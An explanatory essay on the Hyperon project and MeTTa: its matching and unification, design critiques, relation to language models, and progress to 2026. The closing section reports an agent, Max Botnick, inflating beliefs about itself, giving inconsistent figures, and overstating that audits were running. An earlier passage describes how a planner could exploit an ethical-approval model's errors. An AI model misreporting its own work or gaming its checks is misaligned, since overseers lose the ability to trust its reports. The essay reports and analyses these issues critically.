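Potapov wants a system's reasoning rules and programs to be part of its knowledge, so that it can inspect and rewrite them. If Hyperon were a Python library, much of its reasoning would be in Python code outside the Atomspace, and Hyperon could not reason about that code. Other languages come closer to what he wants, but in his view each serves a single paradigm, such as logic in Prolog or probabilistic programming in Church. ProbLog extends Prolog with probabilities, but it is a separate project and does not work with other such extensions.

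Potapov also considered storing Hyperon's knowledge in an existing graph database. These databases hold simple connections, such as "sparrow, is a, bird". A metagraph link can contain other links, so it can also hold "Tom believes that a sparrow is a bird". A graph database needs auxiliary nodes to represent this, and every search then has to treat those nodes specially. Hyperon's most basic operation also needed variables in both the query and the stored facts, which none of the query engines allowed.

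The argument is weaker against Prolog than against Python or graph databases, because Prolog allows variables on both sides and lets a program add and remove its own rules. *MeTTa language transpiler* describes a later system, PeTTa, that translates MeTTa into Prolog, and concludes that a logic language can "easily host" a functional one. Prolog could therefore have been the foundation, even if researchers still wanted a different language on top. Potapov treats a separate syntax as a convenience, since developers could fill the Atomspace from inside an existing language.

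### Atoms, matching and unification

Potapov's part of the 2023 paper teaches MeTTa through short programs. The language has four kinds of atom:

- Symbols, such as `Sophia`, are names.
- Variables, such as `$x`, stand for something unknown.
- Grounded atoms wrap data or code from outside MeTTa, such as a number, a Python function or a neural network.
- Expressions, such as `(Sophia is a robot)`, are ordered lists of atoms and can contain other expressions.

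TrueAGI's *MeTTa language specification*, which documents the current version, keeps these four kinds. Goertzel also belongs to TrueAGI. The interpreter reads a program one atom at a time and stores each atom in the Atomspace. If an exclamation mark precedes an atom, the interpreter instead evaluates it and returns the result.

Suppose the Atomspace contains `(Tom is a cat)` and `(Sophia is a robot)`, and the next line is:

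`! (match &self ($x is a robot) (I know $x the robot))`

Here `&self` means the program's own Atomspace. The `match` operation searches it for expressions that fit the first pattern, matches `$x` with Sophia, and fills in the second pattern to give `(I know Sophia the robot)`. In Goertzel's 2021 sketch, `match` only found the expressions, and a separate operation, `transform`, filled in the second pattern.

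Stored expressions can contain variables too. The matcher then has to find values for the variables on both sides that make the two expressions identical, which is called unification. Potapov's example is the stored expression `(A ($a $a) A)`:

| Query | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `($b (B B) $b)` | Fits. `$b` is A and `$a` is B, so both sides become `(A (B B) A)`. |
| `($b (B B) C)` | Fails. The last item is A on one side and C on the other. |
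| `($b (B $b) $b)` | Fails. `$b` has to be A, so `$a` would have to be both B and A. |

The current specification also rejects any match in which a variable would have to contain itself, such as `$x` = `(S $x)`, because no finite expression fits.

A stored expression that contains a variable can state a general rule. `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` covers every human, so the query `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)` sets `$y` to `(Mortal Socrates)`. A comma at the start of a query joins two patterns, and a variable that appears in both must have the same value in each. With `(Fact (Human Plato))` also in the Atomspace, the query `(, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a))` matches both the rule and the fact and sets `$b` to `(Mortal Plato)`. A programmer can therefore write a rule of inference as an ordinary query.

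### Evaluation as a chain of queries

MeTTa runs programs with the same matcher. To evaluate `(f a)`, the interpreter searches the Atomspace for an expression of the form `(= (f a) $r)` and then evaluates whatever it finds for `$r`. If it finds nothing, it returns `(f a)` unchanged. The equals sign means that the left side can be evaluated as the right, but not the reverse.

Potapov demonstrates this by adding 1 and 1. `Z` stands for zero and `S` for "one more than", so 1 is `(S Z)` and 2 is `(S (S Z))`. The program has two rules:

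- `(= (add (S $x) $y) (add $x (S $y)))` moves a 1 from the first number to the second.
- `(= (add Z $x) $x)` says that zero plus any number is that number.

The interpreter evaluates `(add (S Z) (S Z))` in three steps:

1. The expression fits the first rule, with `$x` as `Z` and `$y` as `(S Z)`. The result is `(add Z (S (S Z)))`.
2. This fits the second rule and gives `(S (S Z))`.
3. No rule fits `(S (S Z))`, so the answer is 2.

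The paper has `Add` instead of `add` on the right-hand side of the first rule. MeTTa treats these as different symbols, so the program as printed would stop after the first step.

The rules are also data that a program can search. Potapov uses the pattern `(= (add $x $y) Z)` to ask which two numbers add up to zero, and gets zero and zero. But this kind of query finds only sums that evaluate in one step. If the pattern ends in `(S Z)`, which represents 1, the query finds 0 + 1 but misses 1 + 0, which takes two steps.

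A second program shows evaluation running in both directions:

| Stored expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(= (croaks Fritz) True)` | Fritz croaks. |
| `(= (eat_flies Fritz) True)` | Fritz eats flies. |
| `(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eat_flies $x)))` | Something is a frog if it croaks and eats flies. |
| `(= (green $x) (frog $x))` | Something is green if it is a frog. |

To evaluate `(green Fritz)`, the interpreter replaces it with `(frog Fritz)` and then with the two conditions, both of which are true. This is an ordinary function call. For `(green Sam)`, it reaches the two conditions and leaves them as they are, since the program contains nothing about Sam. It does not return `False`, so a missing fact does not count as false.

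The expression `(if (green $x) $x (no-answer))` searches for something green. The interpreter follows the same rules with `$x` still unknown. When it reaches `(croaks $x)`, the only stored expression that fits is the one about Fritz, so `$x` becomes Fritz. The second condition is also true of Fritz, so the program returns `Fritz`. A programmer can use one definition of "green" to test a given animal or to find a green one.

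### Features for AGI research

If several stored expressions match, MeTTa returns all the results. This lets a program keep several explanations of an observation until it has more evidence, although the alternatives multiply quickly. Goertzel's 2021 sketch defines a random bit with `(= bin 0)` and `(= bin 1)`. Adding two bits gives four results (0, 1, 1 and 2), and adding ten gives 1,024. The current interpreter returns a bare symbol unchanged, so programmers now have to write `(= (bin) 0)` and call `(bin)`.

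Types are optional in MeTTa. Once a programmer declares `(: S (-> Nat Nat))`, meaning that `S` takes a natural number and returns one, the interpreter reports an error for `(S True)`. Types can also contain values. For example, Potapov defines a list type that includes the list's length, so a list of two numbers has the type `(Vec Number (S (S Z)))`. Types are themselves stored expressions. The designers hoped researchers, and eventually AGI systems, would create new type systems, including ones for uncertain statements. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that efficient checkers for such types are still hard to write.

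A rule can use a grounded atom to call an image classifier, just as it calls `croaks`. OpenCog did something similar in the fat-zebra query of 2019. In the current version, a grounded atom can also have its own matching procedure. Two words could then match when a neural network represents them by similar lists of numbers, an idea Goertzel had included in his sketch.

Programs can rewrite themselves by adding and removing atoms. metta-stdlib's *Atomspace Interaction*, part of a guide to the standard library, gives the example `!(remove-atom &self (= (add) 4))`, which deletes a rule from the running program. This could support the specialization that Potapov had proposed, but a program would have to remove or restrict old rules as well as add new ones. If it only stored the answer to 1 + 1 as a new rule, the old rules would still match, and the interpreter would do the original work anyway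 and return 2 twice.

### Objections to the design

Ivan V., an OpenCog user, read the specification in October 2021 and asked for manual control over how the system finds and chains expressions, which seemed automatic. Goertzel replied that users could write their own matching functions in MeTTa, but that the interpreter would also have built-in ones tuned for the distributed Atomspace.

Programmers need control over chaining because it can run forever. In the addition program, for example, evaluating `(add $x $y)` with both numbers unknown makes the first rule apply to its own result endlessly. Potapov's 2023 lesson recommends `match` to programmers who want to avoid automatic chaining. The current library also has an `eval` operation that takes a single step, such as turning `(double 5)` into `(+ 5 5)` in metta-stdlib's *Evaluation Control*. Programmers can therefore direct the chaining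 themselves, but they still need a good strategy for choosing which rule to try, a problem Potapov had left open in 2016.

In the 2023 Hyperon paper, Adam Vandervorst, who co-wrote the formal semantics, describes several further problems, including inefficiency. When a program puts one `match` inside another, the interpreter runs the inner query once for every result of the outer one. If the outer query finds 1,000 messages, the inner one searches for a matching recipient 1,000 times. Joining the patterns with a comma lets the matcher plan the whole search, but this helps only if the matcher plans well.

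Vandervorst also shows that the form of an expression reveals little about its purpose. He starts with `(= (succ $x) (S $x))`, which defines a function that adds one, and renames its symbols to get `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. The structure is the same, but the reader can no longer see the original intent. Most languages mark a definition with a reserved word, whereas a MeTTa program can rename its symbols while it runs. Vandervorst suggests editors that look up each symbol in the Atomspace and show the programmer what it does.

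Such changes have already broken one developer's program, which used the comma to mean a pair. The MeTTa team later changed `match` so that a comma joined two queries, and the program stopped working. Vandervorst proposes separate namespaces, automatic checks or warnings, but expects a complete solution to take "significant effort". He points out that if `match` were written in MeTTa, a program could analyse its definition and warn of such clashes. But `match` is a grounded atom whose code lies outside the Atomspace, so Potapov's objection to Python applies to it too. The current interpreter is closer to what Potapov wanted, since its developers wrote it in a small core language called minimal MeTTa. However, TrueAGI says that nobody can write an interpreter for that core in pure MeTTa, so there will still be some code that MeTTa programs cannot inspect.

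Unification makes programs harder to follow because information can flow both from arguments to results and back. Vandervorst calls it "a heavy hammer" that many programs don't need. He compares MeTTa with Verse, another recent language that uses unification. *The Verse Calculus* (2023) gives Verse a deterministic semantics, in which the alternatives appear explicitly in the program's text.

Vepstas objected more to the rebuilding than to the language. In March 2023, in the thread Ivan V. had started, he reported that he had put MeTTa on top of the old Atomspace. His version ran "exactly one example", and he expected the rest to be "easy" because OpenCog already had code for unification. If he was right, the team could have had the new language without replacing the old Atomspace. But one example is weak evidence for this, and Vepstas had warned Goertzel two years earlier that programmers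 underestimate how long simple ideas take to implement.

### One language and many methods

Goertzel's theory gave the team a reason to expect that one language could serve many kinds of AI. In 2020 he convinced himself that nearly all the algorithms in his approach to AGI could be approximated with two operations on metagraphs, folding and unfolding. Folding collapses a structure into a result, as when a program adds up a list, and unfolding grows a structure from a starting point. If MeTTa did both efficiently, logical reasoning, evolutionary learning and the other algorithms would benefit.

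That would make the methods faster, but cognitive synergy also requires them to use each other's results. Potapov's own examples show the difficulty. He writes the rule about mortality with `Implies` and the rule about frogs with `=`. A reasoner that looks for `Implies` would never find the frog rule, although both rules are in the same Atomspace. A programmer could write a query that turns every rule of the form `(= ($p $x) ($q $x))` into `(Implies ($q $x) ($p $x))`. The query would correctly produce "if something is a frog, it is green", but it would produce nonsense from Vandervorst's `succ` definition, which has the same form.

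Types could solve this problem, since `green` returns true or false and `succ` returns a number. They would not be enough for two methods that both attach probabilities to statements but calculate them differently. MeTTa makes it easier to write translations between methods and store them where other programs can inspect them, but someone still has to work out what each method's results mean. The system also has to decide which method to run next. Hyperon's discussion forum lists PLN and several other reasoning and learning methods as separate projects. It describes ECAN, which allocates attention and computing resources among them, as responsible for "encouraging cognitive synergies".

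## Large language models, Hyperon's progress and Potapov's position, 2023–2026

Potapov wrote the first MeTTa specification in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made large language models famous. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text. By 2023 they could hold conversations, write simple programs and answer questions on almost any subject, and the Hyperon team had to explain why anyone still needed a different kind of system. Potapov gives his own answer in several passages of the 2023 Hyperon paper.

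### Two roles for a language model

Potapov accepted that adding stored facts and symbolic reasoning to an existing language model would bring short-term results. He doubted that this would be enough for human-level AGI, especially if the prompt was the only connection between them and the model. One alternative he described was to give the model an external memory, a metagraph that it could search and rewrite. The other was to treat the model as a skill or reflex, and let explicit knowledge and reasoning decide when to use it. He thought Hyperon suited the second approach well, though with "sizable challenges".

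Suppose a user tells an assistant that a meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday. In the first design, the language model replaces `(meeting day Monday)` with `(meeting day Tuesday)` in its memory and looks up the entry when someone asks. In the second, a reasoning program calls the language model only to turn the user's sentence into `(meeting day Tuesday)`. The program then checks the new day against people's calendars and decides what to do.

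Potapov used chess to argue that prompts are not enough for AGI. He imagined a language model that plays by calling MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If the user asks for a checkmate with a rook, the model cannot pass on the request, because MuZero was trained only to win. If the user wants to play on two boards and move the same type of piece on both each turn, something has to coordinate two copies of MuZero, and the language model has no information about either position. Potapov concluded that an AGI needs one shared representation of language, the board and everything else that affects its decision.

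Potapov was right about MuZero, but a model that can write code does not have to use it. For the two boards, the model can write a program that uses an ordinary chess engine to rate every legal move. If the best knight moves on the two boards rate 0.8 and −0.3 and the best rook moves rate 0.5 and 0.6, the knight moves total 0.5 and the rook moves total 1.1, so the program moves the rooks. Finding the rook checkmate requires a search several moves deep that counts only rook mates as wins, which is a small change to an ordinary chess program. Today's coding agents can write both programs. They end up with a shared representation, as Potapov said they must, but they build it when they need it.

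Hyperon's version would be permanent and would depend on one basic operation, retrieving information from a store. MeTTa's `match` does this with symbols. Potapov regarded attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier text, as doing the same with numbers. An attention head scores each item against a query and returns a weighted average. If two items score 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. `match` returns every item that fits, without blending them. Potapov wanted programs to chain both kinds of query, but a symbolic rule cannot do much with a blend of 88% one fact and 12% another. The paper mentions a translation between the two but doesn't explain how it would work.

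He named two main challenges for Hyperon. Its metagraphs would have to hold at least as much information as language models absorb in training and be less brittle than the hand-written rules of older symbolic systems. He also acknowledged that Hyperon contains no implementation of universal induction, although the theory motivated its development. Controlling inference over very general probabilistic programs, which he regards as the practical form of universal induction, was one of the project's "running use cases". Hyperon therefore meets the criterion he set in 2018, which required only an attempt to address the problem.

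In an undated interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, Goertzel said that transformers, the networks behind language models, might end up as 20% of an AGI's architecture. He suggested training one on the history of an AI's internal activity so that it could help the system decide what to pay attention to.

### Potapov's public role

In 2023, Potapov was also working on a commercial use of these ideas. Zarqa, a SingularityNET venture, aimed to improve products like ChatGPT by combining them with Hyperon. For a public question session on 24 April, SingularityNET (2023) listed him as Zarqa's Chief AI Officer and Hyperon's project lead.

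Potapov discussed related topics in two undated interviews. On the Finding Genius Podcast, he talked about using symbolic methods to compensate for the limitations of neural networks. On the FutureTech Podcast, he talked about using HyperNets, networks that generate the weights of other networks, to ease the problem of variable binding. Variable binding means applying one rule to whatever fills a slot, as MeTTa does with `$x`. Potapov and Goertzel also have a joint author page at The Next Web, which dates from 2019 or later.

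At Web Summit Rio in April 2024, Potapov said the agents SingularityNET was developing would have long-term memory for events, skills and facts, all connected to reasoning and decisions (Web Summit, *It is inevitable that AGI will be a sentient being*, 2024). These appear to be his latest dated remarks on the subject. In a July 2025 post, SingularityNET (2025) still called him Chief AGI Officer but quoted his words from 2023. It also made his position sound firmer by presenting the use of language models as specialized components as the solution, when he had offered it as one of several approaches.

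### What the developers built

The 2023 plan was to release an alpha, mainly the MeTTa interpreter and the distributed Atomspace, around the end of March 2024. An alpha came out that April. In November 2025, the ASI Alliance, a group formed by SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, announced "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" together with a blockchain for AI agents. *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, a page on the Alliance's community site, calls this the first public release, although the developers had open-sourced their code by 2023.

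In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel describes Alpha 1 as turning AGI architecture "into something you can actually deploy". On Hyperon's forum, a user, Sandra (2025), asked whether Hyperon would run on the Alliance's new blockchain, and the short answer was "not yet". Hyperon can run without a blockchain, so the two statements are compatible. But the same reply described fast, scalable components as something the framework "aims to deliver", which is more cautious than Goertzel's description.

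MeTTa-Motto is the library closest to Potapov's second approach. Zarqa's *Metta Motto* describes version 0.0.12, which provides prompt templates, chains of calls to language models and ways to combine them with other agents. MeTTa rules can include these calls, so a symbolic program can control whether a model is called and how its answer is used. In 2023, Potapov criticised LangChain, AutoGPT and similar tools for controlling language models through improvised code that was hard to combine. MeTTa-Motto controls them from MeTTa, a language designed for combining methods. However, it still connects to them through prompts, which he considered too shallow a connection for AGI.

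The clearest measured progress is in speed. Patrick Hammer, who designed the Prolog-based translator PeTTa, reported in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it is on average at least 500 times faster than Hyperon Experimental, the reference interpreter. Part of the gain comes from the reference interpreter's slowness, since Hammer says it lacks most optimizations. Hyperon's forum also describes MeTTa Morph, which translates a subset of MeTTa into Scheme, as hundreds of times faster, without specifying the comparison. Both translators benefit from decades of other people's work on Prolog and Scheme.

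Another engine, MORK, is meant to speed up the Atomspace itself. It stores expressions in a tree according to their shared beginnings. `(Tom is a cat)` and `(Tom is a dog)` share their first three items, so the tree holds those items once and then branches. A search for `(Tom is a $x)` follows the shared path and finds both endings without checking any expression that starts differently. *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon* sets a goal of handling over a billion atoms on a high-end workstation and describes potential speedups of thousands to millions of times in important uses, but neither figure is a measurement. According to the Alpha 1 announcement, sparse, pattern-heavy tasks are already fast, and later modules will handle denser ones. Neural networks are usually dense, so the slow connection to PyTorch that helped to motivate Hyperon may still need work.

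Senna's design for the distributed Atomspace, which holds knowledge that does not fit on one machine, divides the work between databases. The trial version used MongoDB to find atoms by properties such as their names, and Redis to track which links pointed to which atoms. He also planned a local cache for the atoms most relevant to the current task, because ordinary databases do not predict well which part of a metagraph a reasoning program will need next.

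In 2026, SingularityNET researchers were testing OmegaClaw, an agent that stores its memories in an Atomspace. Hammer was its first and main developer, starting with a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first product of the Hyperon program that an average person can chat with. Ordinary language models handle the conversation, so the design is closer to Potapov's first approach, a model with a rewritable memory. Goertzel says it makes "rather light" use of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning. He finds "more sense of a there there" than in a standard chatbot or agent, but he does not compare it with the same agent without the Atomspace, so his account cannot show how much Hyperon contributes. The team appears to have published no scores for Hyperon on general tests of reasoning or planning.

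### Multi-step reasoning and mathematical proof

The 2023 paper describes multi-step reasoning as difficult for language models, particularly in scientific research and in proving groundbreaking theorems, partly because the models mostly recycle existing knowledge. The paper does not attribute this passage to any one contributor.

The best systems have since overcome this limitation. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI put forward an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions.

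Supporters of Hyperon can reply that such systems are also hybrids, since they run code and use proof checkers. These tools help most in long arguments. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. With a checker that catches every mistake, it can retry the failed step and continue. Potapov wrote more generally in 2023 that symbolic methods were increasingly overcoming the limitations of language models. Neither he nor Goertzel appears to have applied this point to the mathematical results of 2026.

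The reply supports hybrids more than it supports Hyperon. A checker can reject a wrong step, but someone or something else still has to find the right one. For example, the AGI Society reports that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra generated the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra, a language model, then formalized and verified it. In the approach Potapov favoured for Hyperon, explicit reasoning would instead direct the language model.

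Language models have changed Goertzel's own work too. He relied on GPT-5.5-Pro for "the heavy lifting" in a 30-page mathematical paper on honesty in AI, with help from Claude and Gemini. He estimates that this was 20 to 50 times faster than writing it by hand, though he had to correct sloppy parts and does not rank the paper among his better ones.

SingularityNET's 2025 post includes a distinction that holds up better against these results. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the difference between solving an existing problem and proposing a new conjecture, as Riemann did with his hypothesis about prime numbers. A solution to Navier–Stokes does not count as a new conjecture, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before.

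### Memory, world models and what remains untested

The same post cites François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. He observed that making models 50,000 times larger barely improved their performance on such tasks. This was an argument against relying on size alone, and later systems have also improved in other ways. In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores an unfamiliar environment without verbal instructions and must work out both the goal and the rules. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

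Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Potapov had said in 2023 that language models obviously lacked memory and world models. The size of this improvement supports his view that memory is important, but the memory consisted of the model's own earlier reasoning and needed no metagraph. As for world models, Astra could hardly have done so well without some way to predict how each environment would respond, at least for the short time it spent there.

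The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, published its report on 10 September 2026, after Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. The society noted that AGI has no generally accepted test and that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. The possible tests it surveyed include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and tests of paid employment, robot autonomy and independent scientific discovery. Astra also has room to improve on practical computer work, where it scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

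Physical tests fit Potapov's view that an AGI must deal with situations "richer than natural language descriptions". They are no easier for Hyperon, which has yet to show comparable results on any of these tests. The society also warns against crediting one system with the work of several, such as the two OpenAI models that worked on Navier–Stokes. To meet the same standard, Hyperon would have to show that its many reasoning and learning modules work as one system.

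### Safety and values

Most of the 2023 paper's section on beneficial AGI gives Goertzel's views. He expects no strong guarantees about what AGI will do, considers a worldwide pause implausible and sees no reason to think disaster highly likely. He wants many people to control the first powerful systems, and wants those systems to do useful work early on, such as healthcare and education, because he thinks this will encourage compassionate attitudes.

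The paper's most concrete proposal is to give Hyperon a "brain lobe" made from a language model that predicts human ethical judgments. The system would consult it before acting and could treat its approval as one of its main goals. Goertzel recognises that people could trick such a model and proposes using PLN to check its answers. But the system's own planner could also exploit the lobe's errors. If the lobe wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and the planner generates 10,000 of them, about ten will pass, and a planner that looks for the highest approval will tend to find them. PLN would catch these mistakes only if it had better information about the consequences than the lobe did.

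In brief recent remarks at Web Summit Rio, Potapov said that humanity could not risk the use of AGI as a weapon, but that a global ban would be very difficult and developers should instead collaborate on beneficial AGI. He also said that people will accept an AGI as conscious if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a conscious being. This leaves open whether it really is conscious, so the headline of the article reporting his remarks, about inevitable sentience, overstates his reported argument.

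He and Rodionov had addressed the problem in more detail in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), which proposes a version of AIXI that learns the values of people and other mature agents and adopts them as its own. Rewards serve only to start this learning, because an agent that maximises a fixed reward may find harmful ways to obtain it.

There is no public sign that Hyperon implements this kind of value learning or the ethical lobe. Its forum lists MetaMo, a motivation framework meant to keep a system stable and ethically aligned, but the listing gives no test results. Goertzel also told DL News that MeTTa's intermediate language, a form between the source program and the code that runs, should let developers verify in advance what a program will do. Such checks could cover MeTTa code, but they would not establish what a neural network called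 by that code will do.

OmegaClaw has come closest to a working safeguard. The first agent, Max Botnick, had recorded seven beliefs about itself, and questioning by a colleague revealed that five were inflated. When Goertzel showed the agent his paper on honesty, it objected that a system cannot correct contradictions it does not notice. He added scheduled audits that compare separate parts of its memory, and a limit on the dishonesty H that would remain:

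H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

Here θ is the share of hidden contradictions that the audits expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty and B reflects the cost of repairs. The numerator covers the cost of the audits and various errors. The limit is useful only if λθ is greater than B. If B is 1 and θ is 0.286, λ has to exceed about 3.5. If θ is zero, no penalty is large enough.

The agent itself supplied the figure of 0.286, saying that the colleague had caught two inflated beliefs out of seven. It had earlier said that outside questioning exposed five. Goertzel presents the figure as the agent's measurement of its own behaviour and does not mention the discrepancy. He also writes in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". When he asked a few days later, the agent replied that it had built and validated the audits but was not yet running them in its continuous loop.
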